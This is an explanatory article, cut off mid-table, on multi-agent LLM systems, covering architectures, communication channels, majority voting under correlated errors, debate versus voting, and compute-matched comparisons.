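# Multi-agent LLM systems: collaboration, emergent capability, and the risks to control, interpretability and security

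## What a multi-agent LLM system is

A multi-agent LLM system is a group of AI agents, each run by a large language model, that divide a task and exchange messages or files while they work on it. Developers build these systems for tasks such as researching questions on the web, reviewing software and sorting security alerts.

### From language model to agent

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing. It then produces text one *token* at a time, choosing each as a plausible continuation of everything before it. A token may be a short word, part of a long one or a punctuation mark. The more tokens a model reads and writes, the more computation it uses, so tokens also serve as a measure of computation.

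The *context* is the text a model can see while it produces its next token: the instructions, the question, any earlier conversation and whatever the model has written so far. It has a maximum length, and it is the model's only source of information apart from what training left in its parameters. A model retains nothing between one call and the next, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains. A chatbot seems to remember a user's last question only because the software around it pastes the earlier exchange into the new context. So two copies of the same model with different contexts have different information about a job, and neither has access to the text in the other's context until that text is copied into its own.

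On its own, a model only produces text, but *tools* let it take actions. The model writes a request, such as a search query, in an agreed format, and the surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the model's context. Models run code, edit files and send emails in the same way.

An *agent* is an LLM "autonomously using tools in a loop", in the words of Anthropic's engineering article *How we built our multi-agent research system*. The model reasons about the task and requests a tool, the result is added to its context, and the model continues until it produces a final answer or the program stops it. The *harness* is the ordinary code that assembles the context, runs the tools and calls the model again. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a harness.

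### The formal definition

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent system as a set of agents $A$, an environment $E$, a communication topology $C$ and an orchestration policy $\Omega$:

$$S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$$

If $A$ has one member, the system is a single-agent system. If it has more, it is a multi-agent system.

For concreteness, suppose a town council wants a report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. One agent researches prices, another the experience of other towns, and a third the local power grid. These are the agents in $A$. Each consists of a language model, a set of tool calls it may make, a memory, and a decision function $\pi_i$ that maps its history so far to its next action. At step $t$, agent $i$ runs through the loop like this:

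$$\alpha_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t}), \qquad o_{i,t} = E(\alpha_{i,t}), \qquad h_{i,t+1} = h_{i,t} \oplus (\alpha_{i,t}, o_{i,t})$$

The agent picks an action $\alpha$ (say, a search for the purchase price of an electric bus), the environment returns an observation $o$ (the search results), and the harness appends the pair to the history $h$. When the history outgrows the context, the harness truncates it, so an agent on a long job can lose information it read earlier. The subscript $i$ indicates that each agent has its own history, so nothing the price agent finds appears in the grid agent's history automatically.

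The environment is whatever the agents can observe and change through their tools. In this example, it consists of the web, the council's records and the folder that holds the draft. The agents share this environment, so if the grid agent rewrites chapter two, the price agent gets the new version the next time it opens the file.

The topology lists which agents can pass messages to which others. The orchestration policy covers the rest of the group's organisation: how the outputs become one result, whether anyone can overrule a member, whether memory lasts from one round of work to the next, and when the work stops. For the bus report, that means deciding who merges the chapters, whether that editor can reject one, and how many rounds of revision to allow. Often one agent, called an *orchestrator*, splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents, called its *sub-agents*, and combines the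 results. Kim and colleagues also separate communication, which is passing messages (such as a researcher sending in a price table), from coordination, which is directing who does what (such as an editor assigning chapters).

This definition depends on the number of agents, not on whether they influence one another. Ordinary usage better fits a somewhat stricter definition, in which two or more agents with separate contexts affect one another through messages, files or a shared environment. The first multi-agent design below shows the difference.

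### Five architectures

Kim and colleagues compare five architectures and find that the best one depends on the task. Performance ranges from 81% better than a single agent to 70% worse.

With a **single agent**, one loop produces the whole bus report. The agent can use everything it has read, up to its context limit, and makes every decision.

In the **independent** architecture, the three researchers work in parallel without seeing each other's work. Each sends its text to an aggregator, which in this version joins the texts without comparing them or taking a vote. If the price agent assumes buses with a range of 300 kilometres and the grid agent assumes 200, both figures end up in the report. Each researcher makes decisions only about its own chapter. On the stricter reading, this hardly qualifies as a multi-agent system, but it is useful as a control because it shows what parallel work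 achieves without communication.

The **centralized** architecture adds an editor, the orchestrator. Each researcher sees its own assignment and findings. The editor sees what all the researchers send back, though not the pages behind it, and decides what goes into the report and whether to ask for another round. Anthropic's research system works roughly this way. A lead agent draws up a plan and saves it to external memory, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then launches sub-agents, typically three to five, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent decides whether to launch more. At the end, a separate citation agent matches the report's claims to sources.

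The **decentralized** architecture has no editor. Each researcher sends its messages to all the others, and they debate for some rounds until they reach consensus on a common text. Each agent stores its own copy of the debate, which fills up its context.

The **hybrid** architecture keeps the editor but lets some researchers write to each other. The price agent can ask the grid agent directly whether the depot could charge forty buses at once. The editor still makes the final decisions, but may no longer see every exchange that shaped the chapters.

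### Channels

A topology fixes who can reach whom. It leaves open how, and the channel affects what each agent gets to see.

*Messages* reach only their addressees. When they all pass through an orchestrator, it determines what spreads. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, describes a code review in which one sub-agent finds a flaw in the login procedure that bears on another sub-agent's analysis of the architecture. The second sub-agent receives the finding only if the orchestrator recognises the connection and forwards it. A message bus reduces this dependence on the orchestrator. Agents publish messages under topics, and a router delivers them to the agents that have subscribed. New agents can join without any rewiring, but if the router drops a message, the system keeps running with no sign of an error.

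*Shared files* have no addressee. An agent leaves its work in a folder for whoever opens the file next. The author may have no information about who read it. Two agents can also make incompatible changes to the same file.

A *common board* is a store where every agent can post findings and read what the others have posted. If the grid agent posts that the depot's power connection is too weak, the price agent can add the cost of a new cable without waiting for an editor to pass this on. The weak point of this design is that agents can keep responding to each other's posts without making progress, which uses up tokens. Anthropic warns of such loops and recommends an explicit stopping rule, such as a time limit or a cut-off after several rounds with nothing new.

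These are the designed channels. Any place that two agents can both read from and write to will also work as a channel, whether or not the developers intended it.

### What does not count

An agent that searches fifty websites, runs code and edits a dozen files is still one agent, because all the results return to one context and one loop selects the next step. Self-reflection does not add a second agent. An agent that rereads its chapter and corrects a wrong price still has in its context the text that led to the mistake. If a separate agent reviews the draft with only the draft and a list of criteria in its context, there are two agents. Anthropic calls this arrangement generator-verifier and treats it as the simplest multi-agent pattern.

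Majority voting looks more like a group. The software puts the same question to one model many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and keeps the most common answer. Papers disagree about how to classify this method. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), a paper on debate between agents, places it under single-agent reasoning. *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025), a survey that builds its definition around the "collaboration channels" between agents, treats it as a straightforward form of collaboration. The disagreement is partly about words, but the broader usage counts any gain from asking a model twenty times instead of once as evidence for teamwork. On the stricter reading, the twenty samples are not a multi-agent system, because each is generated without access to the others and cannot affect them.

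Tran and colleagues also include mixture-of-experts models, in which a gating mechanism selects which of several "experts" contribute to the output for each input. They call this a blend of competition and cooperation. But in a mixture-of-experts language model, the experts are parts of one network, and the gate chooses among them for each token. The experts don't have their own contexts, use tools or send messages. Mixture-of-experts is a way of building a model, and either a single agent or a whole team of agents can run on such a model.

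### Two hard cases

The boundary between single-agent and multi-agent systems is harder to draw when a single model argues with itself. *Reasoning models* write a long text, the reasoning trace, before they answer, and these traces often read like a conversation, with objections, second thoughts and compromises. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to ordinary models from the same families, and had another language model label the traces. After controlling for trace length, they found that the share of traces in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 posed and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher than for its ordinary counterpart. The share in which it shifted perspective was about 21 points higher. In a separate training experiment,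 a small model developed such habits when the researchers rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format.

The paper calls this a "society of thought", and the text does seem to resemble a debate, but it is still the work of one agent. All the voices share one context, so each has access to everything the others have produced. For example, the voice that objects on behalf of the power grid cannot have access to a document that the voice in favour of electric buses lacks.

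If several voices in one context are a single agent, several agents that all read the same transcript may be one too. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that a single model can reproduce the work of some such teams in one conversation by switching instructions at each step. The team's members must all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions and tools. At each step, a rule picks the next member, which receives its instructions and the full history of the work. The proof also requires that tools return the same results for the same inputs, that the rule depend only on the visible history and tool outputs, and that tokens be chosen deterministically or with the same random numbers in both versions. The proof is by induction. At every step, the team and the single model process the same text with the same underlying model, so they produce the same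 distribution of outputs, and therefore the same distribution of histories at the next step.

A "team" of this kind is a single agent with changing instructions, even if its diagram shows several agents. The proof does not cover the bus team, whose researchers have each read material the others haven't, or teams that combine different models, since one model cannot substitute for another. This is a good reason to include separate contexts in the definition and to be wary of counting agents by their job titles.

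The other hard case is the sub-agent that an orchestrator calls like any other tool. Many real systems work this way. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent creates its sub-agents through tools. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about that system, the programmer Simon Willison recalls finding the same mechanism when he reverse-engineered Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The orchestrator sends a sub-agent a request and gets text back, just as it would with a search engine, so one could conclude that the orchestrator is a single agent with an unusually capable tool.

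Whether a tool call involves a second agent depends on what the call starts. A search engine, or a single model call that summarises one page, does not run a model in a loop, so it is not an agent. If the call starts a model that chooses its own searches, reads the results in its own context and decides what to report, that model is a second agent. The orchestrator then receives only what the second agent reports, not the material it read. Anthropic distinguishes sub-agents that do one bounded task and terminate from teammates that stay alive across many assignments and accumulate context. Teammates have more room to develop habits and specialities, but the difference matters little here because both kinds have separate contexts and both affect the result.

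### Where the idea comes from

Groups of communicating programs are much older than language models. Distributed artificial intelligence emerged as a field in the mid-1970s, and researchers later divided it into two branches. In distributed problem solving, the programs share a goal, and the difficulty is splitting the problem and combining the partial solutions. In multi-agent systems proper, the agents may have different goals and have to bargain. In one common scheme, a program announces a task, others bid for it, and the program agrees on a contract with a bidder. Researchers also designed formal languages for such exchanges, including KQML in the 1990s, so that a program could distinguish information from requests.

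Language models made it possible to skip most of this and let the agents write to each other in English. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the frameworks that set the pattern from 2023 on. CAMEL paired two models in complementary roles to work through a task in dialogue. In MetaGPT, which imitated a software company, a product manager wrote the requirements, an architect turned them into a design, engineers wrote the code, and a tester checked it. ChatDev, also a virtual software company, broke each phase of development into short conversations between an instructor and an assistant. AutoGen was a more general toolkit that let developers define their own agents and conversation patterns. In the older terminology, MetaGPT and ChatDev are examples of distributed problem solving, since the agents share a goal and the designers set the division of labour in advance.

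### Multi-agent in name only?

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, object that much of the work on multi-agent LLM systems has taken the name of the older multi-agent systems field without its substance. In the older literature, an intelligent agent has to be reactive (it responds to changes in its environment), proactive (it takes the initiative towards a goal) and social (it cooperates, competes and negotiates with others, taking their goals into account). They accept that LLM agents are reactive and proactive but mostly deny that they are social, arguing that developers train language models one at a time to answer users, and that any later cooperation comes from the orchestrator, the workflow or the prompts.

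They also criticize two aspects of how these systems run. The first is that most LLM teams take turns or work in parallel batches, while members of real groups start, finish and interrupt at different times. The researchers found only 22 works that model or discuss such asynchronous interaction, although one list of the literature alone has more than 1,400 articles. The second criticism is that relying on English brings back ambiguities that formal languages had removed. For example, "A car is coming" can be a remark or a warning, and the receiving agent has to guess which. They add that some systems are simply ensembles, in which a program combines separate attempts.

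La Malfa and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that none of this is necessary. If an orchestrator and a sensible workflow get the report written, it hardly matters whether the agents are social in the sense of the older literature. Developers at the large companies seem to take this view. But the objection that the agents are not social in that sense is still a good description of these systems, and Anthropic's account of its own research system supports it. The lead agent waits for each batch of sub-agents to finish and cannot steer them in the meantime, the sub-agents cannot coordinate with each other, and one slow search can delay the whole system.

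If the objection is right, these systems are still useful, and most still count as multi-agent systems under the definition above, which requires separate contexts and mutual influence but not autonomy or social skill. However, the name then justifies fewer inferences. Results about negotiating agents from the 1990s and findings about human teams do not automatically carry over to a pipeline with a fixed order of steps. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar point about words like "teamwork" and "discussion", which may suggest more than the systems do. When such a system performs well, the reason may be the workflow's design or the extra computation, and an experiment has to rule these out before anyone can credit the interaction. Oversight may be easier where code fixes who writes to whom and when, because people have already made some of the decisions that a freer group would leave to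 its members.

The objection applies less to some newer designs. In the agent teams that Anthropic described in April 2026, workers claim tasks from a common queue and work on them for long stretches without supervision. A group that works through a common board has no coordinator. These systems have a fair amount of the autonomy and asynchrony that La Malfa and colleagues found lacking, but a more flexible workflow does not guarantee that the models inside it are any better at dealing with other agents.

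## Why several agents can do better than one, and what working together costs

A team of agents runs on the same kind of models as a single agent, whether the team is a fixed pipeline or a loose group around a shared board. Splitting a job changes how many model calls run at once, what text each call has in its context, and how many separate attempts the system can compare. These changes can help only if the task has a suitable structure.

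### Dividing and checking the work

The most obvious gain is speed. If prices, the experience of other towns and the power grid each take twenty minutes to research, one agent needs an hour for the bus report, while three agents working at once need twenty minutes plus the time to assign the parts and merge the results. This usually saves no tokens, since each agent has to read the background. The parts must also be able to start without waiting for one another. The cost of a new depot cable depends on the number of buses, so an agent pricing the cable must either wait for that number or guess it.

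Separate contexts also give each agent less to read. In a long context, a language model can overlook a relevant passage because of its position or the irrelevant text around it. Forty pages of bus prices cannot distract the grid agent, because they are never in its context. This works only if a short assignment can adequately describe the part and a short reply can carry the result, and neither is possible for a contract in which every clause refers to five others.

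Specialization means giving agents different tools, documents, models or instructions. It suits jobs whose parts need different resources, such as a database of grid connections for one part and a program for cost calculations for another. Changing only an agent's job title helps much less. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, gave debating agents personas such as a Zen master who communicates in koans, and tested them on 23 small open models. Accuracy on commonsense questions was several percentage points lower than in the same debate without personas. Teams of three near-identical personas did worst, so the harm seems to come from the persona prompts rather than their variety. Because these personas were deliberately eccentric, the result is weaker evidence against an instruction like "check the grid calculations".

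A second agent can also check the first one's work. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches half of the errors but also rejects 5% of the sound claims. The review removes ten errors and four sound claims. If the reviewer catches only a tenth of the errors, it removes two errors and still loses four sound claims. Checking is therefore worthwhile when it is easier than producing the work, as with a program that a tester can run or a sum that a reviewer can add up again. Where checking takes the same judgement as writing, a reviewer on the same model is likely to miss what the author missed.

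### Pooling independent answers

Several agents can also answer the same question separately and take a vote. Suppose five agents each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five are right:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.6)^3(0.4)^2+\binom{5}{4}(0.6)^4(0.4)+(0.6)^5 = 0.346+0.259+0.078 \approx 0.68$$

If five agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 25 such agents, the figure rises to about 85%. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 describes this effect. It also shows that voting lowers accuracy when each agent is wrong more often than right. Five agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only about 32% of the time.

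If a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that a large enough vote almost always finds the correct answer if it is the single most likely one, even when its probability is well below one half. With enough votes, a correct answer with a 40% chance will almost always beat three wrong answers with 20% each. Voting therefore requires answers that a program can match and count, and agents that are more likely to give the correct answer than any other. A program can't find a majority version of a whole bus report, though it might find a majority for individual figures in it.

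### Correlated errors and the effective team size

The other requirement, independence, is the hardest to meet. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to fail on the same questions.

Score each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two agents' scores. At $\rho = 0$ the scores are uncorrelated, as they are for independent agents, and at $\rho = 1$ the agents always succeed and fail together. If each of $n$ agents is right with probability $p$, the share of right answers in the team has the variance

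$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

For independent agents, the factor in the large brackets is 1. Correlation inflates the variance by that factor, so the team's average is only as steady as the average of a smaller number of independent agents:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This correction comes from survey statistics, where people from the same household or village also give similar answers. Ten agents with $\rho = 0.5$ count as $10/5.5$, or about 1.8, independent agents. As $n$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation a group of any size always counts as fewer than 2.

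| Agents | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| Limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. Adding more similar models could raise that to only about 2.6. The nine models' vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation, independent voters with the same individual error rates reached about 94%.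 Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which the annotators disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models often agree on the same wrong answer, especially when they share a developer. More accurate models agree on wrong answers more often, so voting may improve their results less.

The effective team size measures how much the team's average fluctuates, but it does not determine how often a majority vote is right. For example, a very large team might answer yes-or-no questions with each member right 60% of the time and $\rho = 0.5$. If the agents all give one shared answer to half of the questions and answer the other half independently, the vote is right on 60% of the first half and nearly all of the second, or about 80% overall. If instead every agent always gets three questions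 out of seven right and has an independent 30% chance on each of the other four, the average accuracy and correlation are the same, but the majority is wrong on nearly all of those four. The vote is then right about 43% of the time, less often than a single agent.

Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often the whole team is wrong at once. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a vote can only return an answer that some member gave, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions that at least one member gets right. All 67 of Chen's models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%.

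A vote can also fall far short of this ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### The Ringelmann law

The formula for the effective team size treats $\rho$ as fixed, but the correlation may change as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, propose a law that allows for this. They named it after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose rope-pulling data, published in 1913, showed less output per person in larger groups. The law has two parameters, $c$ and $\beta$:

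$$\rho_N = cN^{-\beta}, \qquad R(N) = \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} = \frac{1}{1+c(N-1)N^{-\beta}}$$

$R(N)$ is the effective team size as a fraction of the real one. The parameter $c$ sets the level of the correlation, and $\beta$ sets how fast it falls as agents join. If $\beta = 0$, the correlation stays constant and the effective team size cannot exceed $1/c$. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective size of a large team grows roughly as $N^{\beta}/c$, without limit but slowly. At $\beta = 0.25$, doubling the effective size takes sixteen times as many agents. The effective size grows roughly in proportion to the real one only if $\beta$ is at least 1.

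A developer can estimate both parameters from a small pilot in which teams of two, three and five agents answer at least 200 questions. For each question, the developer computes the entropy $H$ of the team's answers in bits and takes $2^H$ as the effective number of different answers. For a team of five, this number is 1 if all the agents agree, 5 if they all differ, and about 1.65 if they split four to one. For each team, the developer averages this number over the questions and divides by the team size, then fits the curve to the three resulting points. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests on three model families, these fits predicted the values for teams of 7 to 30 agents with average errors between 5% and 12%.

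In debates on hard arithmetic word problems, a model with 7 billion parameters had $c = 0.57$ and a $\beta$ close to 0. Thirty debating agents had an effective size of 1.79, while the law gives about 1.5 for just five agents. A larger model from the same family had a $c$ of 0.77 and therefore a lower ceiling. Mixing three model families lowered $c$ to 0.35, which raised the ceiling from about 1.7 to 2.9. In these teams, adding a different model increased variety more than adding more copies of the same one.

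The entropy measure, however, counts different answers whether they are right or wrong, so thirty flawless agents would score 1, and thirty agents with thirty different wrong answers would score 30. When each agent reconsidered only its own earlier answer, thirty agents scored 6.1, more than three times the score after debate, but their vote was right on 28.2% of the problems, only slightly more than the 26.4% after debate. Much of the extra variety came from wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured how correlated the agents were in being right or wrong, these teams also reached a limit, at about 1.4.

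The law is therefore a good guide to how repetitive a team's answers will become, but not to how accurate they will be. Its evidence comes mostly from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in teams of up to thirty agents with equal roles and no tools. It does not cover the bus team, whose members read different material.

### What coordination costs

Agents that only vote waste tokens on repeated answers, but they don't have to communicate. Once agents divide up a task, one drawback is that information gets lost in their messages. The grid agent reads fifty pages and sends the editor half a page, so it has to choose what to keep before anyone knows which details matter. If the summary gives the depot's charging capacity but omits that the figure applies only at night, the editor may plan for daytime charging, and nothing in the editor's context reveals the mistake.

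Agents also duplicate work. If five agents need the same 5,000-token brief, each has to read it, for a total of 25,000 tokens. If the orchestrator doesn't separate their assignments clearly, two agents may research the same question, and if their results differ, a third has to find out which is right.

The number of messages also grows faster than the number of agents. If every agent writes to every other agent, $n$ agents send $n(n-1)$ messages in each round, which is 6 for three agents and 90 for ten. Sending everything through an orchestrator reduces this to about $2n$, or 20 for ten agents, but the orchestrator has to read every report, which fills up its context.

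In a group chat, where each agent reads the entire conversation before replying, the tokens grow quadratically. With $T$ rounds and replies of $m$ tokens, the agents together read about

$$m\,\frac{nT(nT-1)}{2}$$

tokens of one another's text. Over three rounds, that comes to $66m$ for four agents and $276m$ for eight. Doubling the team thus roughly quadruples the reading.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, ran such a chat with one to eight copies of the same model. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise to a peak and then fall. To test whether longer transcripts caused the fall, they padded every conversation to the same length with neutral filler. One model's accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They conclude that coordination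 itself causes the decline, because redundant and conflicting lines of reasoning break up the argument. That is plausible, but they used 17 questions per subject and ran each configuration three times, so the peak and the result for eight agents differ by four answers out of 51. A larger test is needed to confirm the fall in accuracy, whereas the growth in tokens follows from the design of the chat.

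### The data-processing argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn the loss of information in messages into a general argument for single agents, which they support with experiments at equal thinking budgets. The argument has five premises:

1. $Y$ is the correct answer, and $C$ is the full context available to a single agent, including its reasoning so far.
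2. The agents in a team work from messages $M$ that other agents produced from $C$, perhaps with some randomness. In symbols, $M = g(C)$, so $M$ depends on $Y$ only through $C$.
3. Processing cannot add information about $Y$. This is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory: $I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$, where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.
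4. The lowest error rate attainable from $C$ is therefore no higher than the lowest attainable from $M$. A predictor with access to $C$ can always generate $M$ from it and then apply the team's own decision rule.
5. The single agent uses its context perfectly, so it attains the lowest error rate that $C$ allows.

The conclusion that a team can at best equal a single agent is proved only for an ideal predictor with unlimited computation. The mathematics in the third and fourth premises is correct, but it does not account for the thinking budget. The result would apply to a real language model only if the model used its context perfectly, and real models do not.

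To show what happens when the assumption fails, Tran and Kiela replace $C$ with a degraded version $\tilde{C}_\alpha$, the part of the context that the agent effectively uses. A larger $\alpha$ means more damage. The inequality still guarantees that $C$ contains at least as much information about the answer as either $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ or $M$, but it no longer determines which of those two contains more.

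Suppose a single agent with a very long context uses 70% of the relevant facts. Sub-agents with short contexts pick up 95% of the facts in their parts and pass on 90% of those, so about 86% reach the orchestrator. If the orchestrator uses them all, the team does better than the single agent, even though its messages lose some facts. If the single agent improves to 90%, it does better than the team. This reason for using a team should therefore matter less as agents get better at handling long contexts.

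The second premise, that the messages are derived from text the single agent already has, can also fail. In the bus team, each researcher finds new pages on the web, so its messages can contain facts that appear in no other context. One could define $C$ as everything the researchers read, but that much text may not fit into one context. The argument is strongest for a self-contained question that fits into one context, and much weaker for a broad search.

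### When debate adds more than a vote

In a debate, each agent first answers alone, then reads the other agents' answers and reasoning and may revise its own. After a few rounds, a vote or a judge decides the final answer. AI safety research also uses "debate" for formal protocols in which debaters try to convince a judge. The guarantees for those protocols depend on optimal play and a specified kind of judge, and *TRACE* (2026) points out that they do not cover ordinary discussion among LLM agents.

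Debate usually beats a single agent, but so does a vote without any discussion. Choi and colleagues compared debate and voting on seven benchmarks with teams of five agents. With one small model, a single agent averaged 62%, the best form of debate 70% and a vote 72%. With another, the figures were 72%, 74% and 77%.

In their explanation, Choi and colleagues treat each agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each possible answer. The agent draws a ball to choose its answer, then adds a ball of the matching colour for each answer it receives from its peers. Suppose an urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for wrong ones, and five peers each have a 60% chance of being right. On average, the agent adds three right balls and two wrong ones, so nine of the fifteen balls are right, which is still 60%. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is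 called a *martingale*. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if that belief equals the average belief of the peers whose answers it receives.

Such a debate doesn't change how accurate each agent is on average, but it can still make the majority vote less accurate. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they copy one another until they all agree, and each is still right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time, because their answers are now correlated and pooling them no longer helps.

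Agents in the urn model count answers without weighing the reasons for them, so a good argument has no more influence than a bad one. The model therefore leaves out the feature that was supposed to make debate useful. Choi and colleagues show how much this matters by freezing every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, which requires an answer key. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%.

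Debate can also be made to favour the truth in more realistic ways, at least in theory. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer tends to rise if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence correlates with being right. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), it tends to rise because agents are trained to criticise what they read in a way that favours correct answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the urn model alongside a theory by Hu and colleagues, in which agents infer an underlying concept from one another's responses and debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about what an agent learns from its peers.

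*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the gain of debate over an initial vote as the number of correct minority answers that debate recovers, plus the correct answers it finds that no agent had at first, minus the correct majority answers it overturns. Suppose a vote gets 70 out of 100 questions right, and at least one agent had the right answer on 15 of the others. If debate recovers six of those 15, finds one new correct answer and overturns three correct majority answers, the score rises by four points. If it overturns seven, the score stays the same.

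Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents respond to reasons by giving them arguments for right and wrong answers, matched in length and with the answers removed. With both models and on both sets of questions, the correct reasoning moved the agent further towards the right answer. In a separate test, they applied the same final judging step before and after discussion. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to about 78.5% after three rounds, so the discussion itself added about two points. In their main comparison, ordinary debate with one model averaged 74.8%, against 71.6% for a vote over twenty samples, but most of that difference came from one subject with only 60 questions. On a set of mathematics problems, debate with the other model did worse than the initial vote, even though a minority of agents had the right answer on some problems and debate could have recovered it.

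Ferreira and colleagues report less favourable results. They compared three agents debating over three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers, so both methods generated the same number of responses. Debate tied on three tasks and lost by 2.3 points on commonsense questions, while using 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. Some of the improvement that looks like persuasion may come from giving agents a second attempt. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's arithmetic test, where a single agent was right 10% of the time, thirty agents that reconsidered only their own answers improved about as much as thirty that debated.

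Debate is therefore most likely to help when agents disagree at first, at least one of them is right, and the model can recognise a good argument it did not produce. If the first answers are unanimous, discussion can help only by producing an answer that no agent had given. A system that votes first and debates only when the vote is split avoids most of the cost of debate and some of the damage it can do.

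## Whether a team beats a single agent at the same cost

If five agents produce a better bus report than one agent but read and write five times as many tokens, the improvement may come from their teamwork or from the extra computation. To separate the two, an experiment has to give both sides the same model, tools and total number of tokens, including those the agents use to read each other's messages. Many reports of gains instead compared a whole team with one short run of the same model. Experiments that come closer to equal conditions give mixed results, which depend mostly on the task.

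### What counts as the same cost

Depending on the study, researchers have equalised total tokens, thinking tokens (the text a model writes while reasoning, without the prompts and messages it reads), model calls, money or time. No experiment can equalise all of them at once, and the choice affects the result. Five agents working in parallel for an hour do about five times as much computation as one agent, so equal time favours the team. Equal thinking tokens also favour the team, because that measure doesn't count the messages agents read.

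*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes a rule for such uneven comparisons. A team gets credit for a gain only if it beats a method without communication that used at least as much of the resource in question. The claimed gain fails if a method without communication does equally well with the same amount of the resource or less. Under this rule, a loss still counts against a team that used more of the resource, but a win by that team is only weak evidence of a gain.

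In the debate experiments by Choi and colleagues, debate's average lead of 4.5 points over a single run has two parts:

$$\underbrace{4.5}_{\text{debate vs. one run}} = \underbrace{-3.1}_{\text{debate vs. vote}} + \underbrace{7.6}_{\text{vote vs. one run}}$$

The vote did better at a lower cost, since it used only the agents' answers from before the discussion.

For a debate with $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, in which each agent reads its peers' latest messages, the number of separate answers that cost the same number of tokens is

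$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

where $r$ is the reply's share of the tokens in one ordinary call. If prompts and replies are equally long, $r$ is one half, and a two-round debate among five agents costs as much as 20 separate answers. The fair opponent for that debate is a vote over 20 answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies on this basis. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single run in which the model always picked the most likely token. When the team was compared with repeated sampling instead, 53 of those gains disappeared or became losses. Two of the nine studies appear later in this section, so the audit is not independent evidence for their results.

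On exam questions, the remaining differences are small and don't consistently favor either approach. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test with an open model, debate scored 1.5 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports a lead of 1.3 points for debate at equal compute, and of 2.7 points for a method in which models read several answers and write a combined one. Its tests included the same exam, MMLU-Pro.

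### Six tasks and five architectures

The differences are much larger on tasks that require tools and many steps. Kim and colleagues tested the five architectures described earlier on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The study has since appeared in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

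The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from that rate for two kinds of team. In an independent team, nobody compares the agents' work, and in a centralized team an orchestrator reviews it.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
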